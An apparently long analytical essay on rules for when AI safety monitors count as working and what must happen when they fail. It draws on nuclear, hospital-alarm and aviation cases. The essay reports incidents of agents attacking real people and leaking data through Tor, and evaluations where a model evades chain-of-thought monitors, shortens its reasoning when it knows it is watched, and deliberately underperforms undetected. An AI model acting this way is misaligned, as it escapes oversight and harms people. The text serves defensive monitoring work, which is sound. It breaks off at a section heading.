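Human reviewers quickly reach capacity. At ten minutes per run, one person can read 48 runs in an eight-hour day, so reading all 20,000 would take 417 people. Nine people could read the 400 runs with the most sensitive access. The reviewers then act as a monitor, so the developer has to test them with known cases too. Lowering the alarm threshold to send reviewers more runs helps only while they have time to read the extra runs.

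Removing permissions doesn't depend on detection. An agent without access keys or a connection to the outside can't send a key out of the network. It could still alter its own logs, so the developer would also have to store them where the agent can't change them.

Returning to an older version of the agent helps when the monitor fails because of a new version, but not when the fault lies elsewhere, such as in a log that drops commands. The old version must also be ready to run, and the monitor's test on it must still be valid. A slower model may be easier to monitor if it has to write out steps that a newer one can do silently.

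A sudden stop can be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching someone may need to move to the least risky available position instead. A coding agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. The rule should therefore specify where an agent may safely pause.

OpenAI has a similar deadline for suspicious behavior by its models. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and tells staff to pause the behavior within 30 minutes unless they can conclusively rule out malice. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and the same should apply when a monitor is in doubt. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

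A developer can combine these actions in a table like the one for the neutron detectors. The following invented entries extend the specification of the coding monitor:

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor inoperable for one band of transcript length | Send every run in that band to a reviewer | Before the run continues |
| Monitor inoperable for all runs | Remove access keys and outside connections, AND store the logs out of the agent's reach | 15 minutes |
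| The same | Return to an agent version with a valid monitor test, OR allow only work that a reviewer approves step by step | 24 hours |
| Any action above not completed in time | Pause all runs at the next safe point | One hour |
| Any of the above | Recheck all affected runs since the last passed test | 7 days |

The fourth row keeps a missed deadline from becoming an informal extension. The fifth row covers runs from before anyone discovered the fault. With weekly tests, up to 140,000 runs may need rechecking, far too many for people to read. Once the monitor works again, the developer can run it over the stored transcripts. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it would flag about 700 harmless runs, which would take one reviewer about 15 days to check. If the fault was in the transcripts, the developer needs another record, such as the server's log.

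### Pauses at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2026, AISI and two leading developers had to take steps like these in response to incidents rather than failed monitor tests. AISI's case is the best documented. In August, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during a security test.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

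On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Within an hour of the alert, staff ended all the evaluation's runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25, so detection took up to three days.

AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. An operability rule requiring one would have prevented the agents from starting with open internet access. AISI also acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. If its rules had listed new models as voiding events, AISI would have had to reconsider that risk.

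AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them:

- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring in real time that can flag or block actions outside the task
- a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments, including checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

The third condition addressed a fault in the test itself. In some runs, a wrongly configured prompt had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond its scope. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, AISI announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most evaluation activity that week. It described this as the first phase of a longer effort.

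The incident report words these conditions as changes to make, without specifying what the changes must achieve. A developer that adopts them for its own monitors should add numerical targets, since a monitor that catches only half of the dangerous actions could still count as "monitoring in real time".

Models in a cybersecurity evaluation breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on all models slated for deployment and used the time for smaller training runs and for evaluating safeguards, CPO Magazine reported. OpenAI also restricted access to tools and networks and paused work on its Astra models that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

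OpenAI lifted the restrictions in stages, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It restored a more limited way to run code, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. A significant number stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to better-secured environments, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work in the move. This order makes sense for monitors too, because a general pause can also stop the work needed to repair them.

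Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after similar incidents, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. It also temporarily stopped its internal cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. All three organizations suspended valuable work, but only after agents had acted outside their limits. An operability rule is meant to trigger the same steps earlier, when a test shows that the monitor would probably miss such an act.

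### A certificate that must be renewed

In March 2026, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, tested software that chooses the response itself. Their controller supervises a classifier whose inputs change over time. At each step it does the following:

1. It compares recent inputs with earlier ones and estimates what kind of drift is under way, if any.
2. It requests the correct answers for a random sample of recent cases and calculates a certificate, an upper bound on the classifier's current error rate. The bound is the error rate in the sample plus an allowance for chance.
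3. If the bound is at most 20%, the classifier continues, perhaps with a cheap correction. If the bound is higher, the controller hands cases to a fallback such as human review and schedules a return to an earlier version or retraining.

Normal operation therefore depends on recent evidence. When the correct answers arrive late, the controller has a smaller sample, the allowance grows, and the certificate may lapse even if nothing is wrong with the classifier.

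The table shows results for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The costs, in arbitrary units, are 0.3 for handing over cases, 1.5 for returning to an earlier version and 12 for retraining.

| Policy | Total cost | Steps with an error rate above 20% | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
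| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Controller without the certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the certificate | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

Alarms alone added little overhead but left the classifier above the limit for 46 steps, because they triggered no action. Adding the certificate to the controller raised the overhead by about a third and removed all seven remaining violations.

Lamaakal and colleagues then added noise to the signals that the controller uses to detect drift:

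| Noise level | Total cost | Steps above 20% | Steps to recover | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 25.1 | 0 | 64 | 12% |
| 0.50 | 26.0 | 1 | 70 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 27.3 | 2 | 78 | 18% |

Noisy drift signals mostly wasted effort and affected safety only slightly. The certificate depends on checked answers, not on the drift signals, so a misleading signal alone could not keep a bad classifier in normal operation.

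The guarantee is less certain than these results suggest. The controller requests at most 64 cases at once, and a sample of that size needs an allowance of at least 31 percentage points under the paper's formula, so the bound would exceed 20% even if the classifier had made no errors. A valid certificate would require about 180 error-free cases at the first step and about 370 by step 1,000. The controller may combine samples from many steps, but the paper doesn't make this clear, and it limits the total to 3,000 requested answers.

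The method also counts errors only on the cases that the classifier keeps, so it ignores any mistakes people make on the cases handed to them. Handing cases to people therefore reduces the measured error rate, and the method assumes a very small penalty for doing so.

A developer could not apply this certificate directly to a monitor for rare dangers. If one run in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time and could easily obtain a certificate. A random sample would also need about 29,000 runs to include 29 dangerous ones. The developer therefore has to base the certificate on known dangerous cases, with a separate bound on the false alarm rate. The developer would still have to renew it before normal operation continues.

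### Returning a monitor to service

A repaired monitor should stay out of service until the developer has shown why it failed and that it now works. The developer needs a cause that explains the failed test, such as the agent starting to abbreviate its commands. Undoing the supposed cause should restore the monitor's performance on the cases it missed. If it doesn't, the developer has probably found a different fault from the one that caused the failure.

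A repaired monitor needs a new test with fresh cases, because the engineers used the earlier ones to make the repair. The test must also use the agent version that the monitor will watch. In the running example, the monitor may miss at most ten of 260 cases. The kind of input that the monitor failed on, such as transcripts in one language, needs a separate result.

Each retest gives a faulty monitor another chance to pass by luck, so a developer can require two passes in a row after a failed retest. A monitor that still catches only 94% of dangerous runs would pass two 260-case tests less than 1% of the time, while one that catches 98% would pass both about 97% of the time.

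The new test should include live exercises with a fake access key as well as finished transcripts, because a repair can break something that used to work.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company tested the barriers around its models by having its strongest models attack the rebuilt environments. The models looked for ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Before relying on a repaired monitor again, a developer can similarly have its most capable agent try to evade it.

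The required actions should stay in place until the monitor has passed its operability tests, and the developer should then lift them gradually. For example, reviewers could keep reading the 400 most sensitive runs each day for two weeks while the monitor scores them too. If the reviewers find a danger that the monitor missed, the restrictions will still be in place. The developer should restore outside connections and access keys last, after rechecking the runs from the period when the monitor may have been failing.

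The monitor's operating history also restarts when it returns to service. If the monitor ran for 300 days before the failure, that record applies to the version before the repair, so the developer should go back to the short test interval it used when the monitor was new.

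## How operability rules fail in use

A company can write a careful operability rule and still rely on a monitor that doesn't work. Staff may stop responding to alarms, managers may relax a limit when it would halt work, or a software change may remove a safety function without anyone noticing. Several monitors may also lose the same input, or the system they monitor may influence the data they receive.

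### Alarms that people stop answering

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and the patient needed treatment or a second opinion. By this standard, 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

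The researchers then measured how long nurses took to enter the room or look in after a potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was there. The table shows the response times from their statistical model:

| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
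| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for workload, and a patient with many alarms may have a busier nurse. Response times were also less even than the averages suggest. On the ward, the median response was slightly faster after 80 or more nonactionable alarms than after fewer than 30, but a quarter of the alarms in the 80-or-more group went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer.

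A later study by the same group found a mean response time of more than ten minutes, according to PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary on a US patient-safety site. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and other alarms in 10.4 minutes. The nurses were evidently still listening, but had learned which alarms seldom mattered. The group concluded that long-term exposure to useless alarms may affect response times more than recent alarms do.

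Staff can miss alarms about the monitor itself in the same way. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded about 2.56 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days, including silent text messages. Technical alarms, such as warnings of a noisy signal, made up 31% of the total. If the noise continues, the monitor suspends all detection of abnormal heart rhythms, including lethal ones, and sounds a continuous tone. Staff have to notice that tone among 187 audible alarms per bed per day.

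An AI developer could create a similar problem with the charts it uses to check for drift. If each chart gives a false signal about once every 470 days, 50 charts together give one every nine or ten days, on top of the monitor's own false alarms.

Early signs of alarm fatigue include slower responses, alarms closed within seconds, and alarms switched off. The developer can measure the effect by putting known dangerous runs into the reviewers' queue without marking them. If a monitor catches 96% of dangerous runs but reviewers dismiss 30% of real alarms, the two together stop only 67% of dangerous runs.

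Training staff helps a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before they received a manual on managing alarms and to 53% afterward. Ineffective responses included silencing or ignoring an alarm without looking for its cause.

Reducing the number of useless alarms is more promising. Drew and colleagues found that many false alarms came from weak signals in some of a patient's heart recordings when others were clear, so they recommend that monitors use all the recordings. They also suggest adjustable delays for some alarms, so that brief changes don't trigger them. But a delay doesn't help when the harm takes only seconds. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also causes monitors to miss more dangers.

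### Limits that give way under pressure

In March 2002, the owner of Davis-Besse, a nuclear reactor in Ohio, found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded the lid down to a thin inner lining. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, describes how the reactor came to operate in this condition.

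Davis-Besse's technical specifications allowed no leakage through the boundary around the coolant, and required a shutdown within 36 hours if the plant found any. After another plant discovered serious cracks, the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most susceptible reactors to inspect them by December 31, 2001, or justify a later date. FirstEnergy, Davis-Besse's owner, wanted to wait until the plant's refueling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but the agency then agreed to let the company wait until February 16.

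GAO criticized this decision. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, but the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak at Davis-Besse, which it could get only by shutting the plant down. The agency had no guidance written for shutdown decisions, so it used its guidance for license changes. In September, its staff had found that the plant did not meet four of the five safety principles in that guidance.

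The NRC estimated that the extra seven weeks added a 1 in 200,000 chance of damage to the reactor core. This was ten times the limit in its guidance for relaxing technical specifications, and the estimate did not include corrosion. The agency did not give FirstEnergy its written assessment until a year later.

The NRC's inspector general had already concluded that the agency made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected this. The original request had allowed owners to justify a later date, and the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the short delay raised no significant safety concern. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and they had not known about the corrosion. Meserve did accept that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to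 support or refute the financial motive.

Meserve's defense is reasonable for the cracks, but the staff had judged the delay only against the danger they knew about, which did not include the corrosion. Short waivers also tend to look safe because each adds little risk, but seven waivers of seven weeks would cover nearly a year.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant tolerated monitor failures for years. The radiation monitors that sampled the air around the reactor normally needed new filters once a month. Between 1998 and 2002, boric acid clogged the filters and made the monitors inoperable hundreds of times. The filters also collected rust particles. FirstEnergy treated the repeated cleaning of the air coolers as routine maintenance, and an NRC inspection report called the signs of leakage a distraction to staff. Each fix restored the equipment, but the boric acid was evidence of a leak that was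 damaging the reactor vessel.

The limit on unexplained leakage, one gallon (3.8 liters) per minute, was also too high to help. FirstEnergy later estimated that the corroded spot leaked 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of the limit. Total unexplained leakage had risen from at most 0.06 to between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons per minute, but the NRC did not pursue the increase because the total was still within the limit.

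Waivers granted soon after failed tests are a sign that limits are giving way, as are repeated outages with the same cause. A developer can counter this with a few rules:

- A limit may change only while the monitor is passing its tests, and the new value applies from the next test.
- A waiver needs a written reason before it begins, an expiry date, and a signature from someone who does not bear the cost of an outage.
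- After a third outage with the same cause in three months, the monitor stays out of service until someone has found and removed that cause.

The NRC has a formal procedure for excusing a reactor from a specific requirement. David Lochbaum, director of the Nuclear Safety Project, strongly criticizes the agency in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation* (2013) but accepts that this procedure produces a structured, reasoned analysis.

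Banning waivers altogether would be risky, because an outage can be more dangerous than operating with a doubtful monitor. Procedures also depend on someone enforcing them. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC declined, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

### A function that nobody knows is missing

An aircraft's wings can stall if their angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The Boeing 737 MAX has a sensor for this angle on each side. An "AOA Disagree" alert was meant to warn pilots when the two readings differed, much as a channel check does in a nuclear plant. The alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft.

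In its final report on the 737 MAX (2020), the House Transportation Committee traced the failure of the angle-of-attack disagree alert to a software fix. The alert was standard, but a dial showing the angle was an optional extra. In November 2014, Boeing told its software supplier, Collins, that the alert should not depend on the dial. The following May, Boeing reported a separate fault: the alert could appear even when a sensor was supplying no valid data. Collins corrected this by making the software check that the dial was displayed before showing the alert, which disabled the alert on every aircraft without the dial. Boeing retested the software, confirmed that the reported fault was gone, and closed the case.

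Boeing discovered the missing alert in August 2017, three months after airlines had started flying the aircraft. An internal review concluded that the problem did not affect safety, and the company postponed the repair until 2020. One employee argued for a bulletin telling pilots that they might not have the alert. Boeing did not send one, and its manuals continued to describe the alert. By the time a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

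The flight-control function MCAS relied on one angle sensor, and both fatal 737 MAX crashes involved faulty sensor data. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintained that the disabled alert for bad sensor data was not critical to safety because it only supplemented other instruments. Indonesian investigators nevertheless listed the disabled alert among the factors contributing to the crash they investigated, as World of Aviation reported. Nobody can say whether the alert would have prevented that crash, but the investigators found that its absence had hindered the engineer who tried to fix the aircraft after its previous flight. An alert about a bad input can therefore help maintenance staff even if it comes too late for the crew.

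The FAA also held that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft, whether or not it was critical. Under an operability rule, everyone who relies on a monitor should likewise hear immediately that it is missing, even if its owner considers the loss harmless. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, later asked the transportation department's inspector general to review the FAA's failure to act against Boeing.

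When a monitor function is missing, the only sign is usually a lack of alarms, which is informative if alarms are normally frequent. At 20,000 runs a day and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the coding monitor should raise about four false alarms an hour. If runs arrive evenly through the day, a working monitor has about a one in 4,000 chance of raising no alarms in a two-hour period. An alert that normally appears once a month has about a 5% chance of staying silent for three months even when it works, so rare alerts need deliberate tests.

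The tests have to cover the whole function in each configuration that people use, including after a repair to something else. This can become impractical, since ten on/off settings already allow 1,024 combinations. A developer can instead send a known dangerous case through the monitor whenever a deployment starts, which tests the combination in use. The developer also has to repeat this check after each update, since an update could remove the function.

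Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree. The comparison now works without pilots having to notice a message, but it still can't detect when both sensors are wrong in the same way.

### Monitors that degrade together

The Rosemount transmitters could lose oil together and still give matching readings. Readings that seem independent can also share an input. The heart monitors that Drew and colleagues studied provided seven recordings of the heart's electrical activity but calculated them from five electrodes, so one loose electrode could spoil several recordings.

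Little is known about which AI monitors share such weaknesses. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (2026), by Taylor and four co-authors, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways AI oversight could degrade. In a personal introduction to it, Taylor calls for research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail together or degrade at the same time for the same reasons.

A developer can start by comparing which dangerous runs its own monitors miss. Suppose two monitors each miss 13 of the same 260 known dangerous runs, or 5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same run 0.25% of the time, which is fewer than one of the 260 on average. If they both miss the same eight runs, the pair misses 3.1%, about 12 times as many.

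Shared misses in one test don't show whether the monitors would degrade together later. To find out, the developer can damage one input at a time and repeat the test. The catch rates below are invented:

| Change | Monitor reading the chain of thought | Monitor reading actions | Probe reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 82% | 85% |
| Reasoning cut to half its length | 71% | 82% | 85% |
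| One command in ten missing from the log | 94% | 74% | 85% |
| New version of the agent | 78% | 70% | 55% |

Shorter reasoning and missing commands each mainly affect one monitor, so the other two still provide some protection, but a new version of the agent weakens all three. The rule should therefore treat all three as inoperable when the agent changes. The required action, such as removing the agent's access keys, should not depend on any of them.

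In ordinary operation, shared degradation is hard to notice because the monitors may continue to agree. The clearest sign is that their results on known cases get worse at the same time.

The usual remedy is to use more varied monitors, but some monitors are weaker than others. *Loss of Oversight* describes action monitoring as a minimum that is not enough by itself. It describes methods that read a model's internal state as promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. If the chain of thought stops being informative, a developer may still have several working monitors, but they could all be weaker than the one it lost.

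### Inputs that the watched system can influence

The nuclear setpoint method allows for random errors, whose size engineers can estimate from past data. The method does not work if someone controls the error. A deliberate error can be absent from every test and appear only when it does harm, so past data cannot establish how large or frequent it will be.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines this problem in mobile networks. Runtime assurance lets an untested AI controller run a system alongside a monitor, which switches control to a simpler, verified fallback if the system approaches an unsafe state. The safety guarantee normally assumes that the monitor's readings are exact or have random errors with a known rate. But in a mobile network, many readings come from users' phones, which an adversary may control.

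Al-Eryani proves a necessary and sufficient condition for the guarantee to still hold, assuming no measurement noise and a monitor that intervenes only once the system has left a set range. If an adversary controls *q* of the monitor's input channels, the channels left after removing any 2*q* must be enough to distinguish safe from unsafe states.

Thermometers that should all give the same reading illustrate the reason for the factor of two. If an adversary controls two out of five, the three honest ones form a majority. If the adversary controls two out of four, an operator may see two high readings and two low ones and be unable to tell which pair is honest.

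When the condition fails, a safe and an unsafe course of events can produce identical readings. Even a monitor with unlimited computing power and a perfect model of the system must then either interrupt some safe operation or miss some danger. The guarantee fails completely once the adversary gains a certain number of channels, with no gradual weakening before that.

The most effective remedy is to add channels that the adversary cannot influence. In the network Al-Eryani analyzed, adding three such counters raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. Once the trusted channels are sufficient on their own, the monitor can tolerate any number of corrupt channels among the others. Authentication is not a substitute, because it confirms where a reading came from but not that the reading is true.

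Al-Eryani applies the same argument to monitors that read only messages written by AI agents. These monitors have no trusted channel, so they can't tolerate any corrupted channels. The proof uses equations for how a physical system changes. Language models have no comparable equations, so the exact numbers don't apply to them, but a developer can still ask whether the watched agent can influence each input.

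The agent that the coding monitor checks writes its own chain of thought, but a server outside the agent's control can record its commands. Given only the commands, the monitor caught 71% of dangerous runs in its weakest band. If an agent shapes its reasoning to mislead the monitor, the commands are the only trusted input, and they are not enough to support a claim that the monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs.

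A monitor that scores well in tests can still miss most dangerous runs in use. If it misses 4% of dangerous test cases, it should miss about 4% of real ones only if the real ones are a similar mix. If an agent's dangerous runs are mostly the kinds the monitor misses, the real miss rate could be close to 100%. A possible sign of this is a growing gap between what the monitor finds in the agent's reasoning and what reviewers find in records the agent cannot alter. This check helps only with harm that leaves a trace in those records.

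### Training against the measure of monitor health

A model can distort a monitor's input without intending to deceive. Training by reward strengthens whatever behavior earns a higher score. If developers reward a model for scoring well on a measure of monitorability, it may learn to write more informative reasoning, or it may learn to write reasoning that scores well without being more informative.

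Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model's reasoning has stopped being informative. A health check passes informative reasoning 95% of the time and uninformative reasoning 20% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance that the reasoning is uninformative to 2.3%. If training then teaches the model to pass 95% of the time whether or not its reasoning is informative, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. The model scores better, but its score is no longer evidence about its reasoning. Google saw a related effect when it accidentally penalized shortcuts in a Gemini model's written reasoning.

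Developers can weaken a measure even without using it as a reward. Suppose a company trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the highest monitor catch rate. If the versions are equally monitorable and each result has a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best result will be about three points too high on average. That equals the whole drift allowance in the coding monitor's 96% limit. Retesting the chosen version on fresh cases corrects this bias, but not the effects of training on the measure.

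*Loss of Oversight* recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they remain an independent check. Taylor and coauthors add that these sources should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those used in training. They also want risk assessments to forecast whether the properties the assessments rely on will last, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire".

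If the trained measure improves while the independent one stays flat or falls, the developer should suspect that training has affected the score more than the reasoning. But keeping the independent measure out of the reward does not fully protect it. Training on one kind of output may change another, and developers who repeatedly adjust training after seeing the independent result are gradually optimizing for it too.

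Avoiding all training for oversight would also rule out training models to be honest and forthcoming, which many of the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* thought could become a central part of oversight as chain-of-thought monitoring weakens. They disagreed about whether the effects would carry over to real use, since a model might behave well only to satisfy the training process. A developer that takes this approach needs at least one measure that has played no part in training, and has to replace that measure once it has influenced many training decisions.

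## Applying the rules to monitors that read a model's reasoning

Language models write a chain of thought because it helps them solve problems. Monitors can read it too, but ordinary training does nothing to preserve this side effect. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how reliable this input remains. In September 2026, OpenAI published enough figures on one model, GPT-6 Astra, to apply an operability rule to the monitors that watch it.

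### Evidence up to May 2026

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a language model reading the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3-mini could catch it cheating on coding tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). Reading the chain of thought could work far better than watching only actions and answers, and GPT-4o was an effective monitor even though it is a weaker model than o3-mini.

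In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity. They argued that a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token, so to carry out a longer series of steps they must write down an intermediate result and read it back. On easier tasks a model doesn't need to write anything, though it usually does. A monitor is more dependable on hard tasks, because a model that writes only out of tendency can stop doing so after the next round of training.

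Korbak and colleagues described four ways in which this input could get worse:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable, so the text could drift away from normal English.
- A developer may train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, and so make it less accurate.
- Training the final answers can also change the reasoning, since the same network writes both.
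- New architectures could let a model take many steps internally without writing anything.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" advises developers to publish monitorability results and use them in decisions about training and release. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. The paper considers it unclear how much monitorability is enough for safety, so it sets no operability limit.

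In December 2025, OpenAI tracked two of its large reinforcement-learning runs with its suite of 13 evaluations. Monitorability rose in the first steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that training at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but it had tracked only two runs and warned that much larger ones might differ. It also found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The small model needs more computing power to do this, and OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax".

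OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested whether models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words, while answering test questions. The leading models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. OpenAI took this as good news, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase may also be unable to hide a plan. The trends were also encouraging, since models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and one open model's control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

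The test can provide the early warning OpenAI described only for models that someone has tested. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

By May 2026 the outlook was worse. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined five sources of evidence about a model: its behavior, its chain of thought, its internal activations, the way it stores memories, and training for honesty. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers intervened. Taylor adds in a summary of the paper (2026) that some of the more than twenty ways oversight could weaken were already happening.

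One of the risks it describes would make operability rules much harder to follow. Today's systems store memories and exchange messages as text, which a monitor can read. Future systems might store memories in a form that people can't read, or keep updating their weights between sessions. Any retraining voids a monitor's test, so if a model's weights changed after every session, its monitor would need a new test each time.

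### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI repeated the test of control and compared chains of thought of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

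Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the earlier trend. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that architecture changes do not explain the difference.

Tests of control over wording measure only an ability, so OpenAI also measured what monitors could detect. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor in the ordinary tests, most of which came from the 2025 suite. In the sabotage tests, OpenAI gave Astra a secret harmful task and told it to avoid detection.

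| What the monitor reads | Ordinary tests, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Sabotage tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower monitorability at most lengths | Astra evaded the monitor much more often than Sol |
| Actions only | Higher | Much better detection than from reasoning alone |
| Both | Lower at most lengths | A specialized monitor missed almost nothing |

Most of the decline in the first row came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out the evidence a monitor needs, and it wrote little or nothing more often than Sol did. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, much of the gap closed, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion.

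The improvement in the second row is partly real, because in some tests Astra's final answers revealed more about how it reached them. But in a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better only because it hid them less skillfully.

Astra's reasoning also changed when it was told about a monitor. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message saying that such a monitor was watching, but didn't ask Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the catch rate fell substantially. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught every attack.

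Deliberate underperformance on tests was the hardest behavior to detect. OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. On a coding benchmark, it caught none of Astra's deliberate errors.

Access to the full record helped little here. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught 2.1% of the underperformance on the coding benchmark when Astra was trying to avoid detection. On the knowledge questions, it caught almost nothing from either Astra or Sol, whether or not the model was trying to hide, so Astra did not cause that failure.

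OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only with written reasoning, and told it to work on them secretly during a coding task. A monitor with the full record detected this every time. The result supports the argument that a model can't hide reasoning it has to write down, but that argument applies to fewer tasks the more a model can do without writing.

### How much Astra can do without writing

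Before Astra's release, AISI measured how hard a problem the model could solve without writing any reasoning, and OpenAI included the results in its system card. AISI rated difficulty by the time people need to solve a problem. Astra solved half of the competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes. For Sol the figure was 3.6 minutes, so this time horizon grew almost ninefold in one generation.

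If the result carries over to other work, operators can no longer assume that a task that takes ten minutes of thinking will leave a written trace for the monitor to read. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training, which would inflate its score. Testing time was short, and AISI did not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. It also did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

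AISI found two further problems with the input. First, Astra's reasoning is still generally understandable, but it is compressed and contains more unclear phrases than Sol's. Second, outside users receive summaries of the reasoning, not the raw text, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. AISI had planned to monitor its own cyber evaluations by reading the summaries, so its monitor would have lost most of its input. This loss is at least easy to detect, because software can count missing summaries.

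These results fit the wider decline that Taylor and colleagues reported in December. AISI had been tracking such properties in its tests of new models since May.

### The Gemini training error

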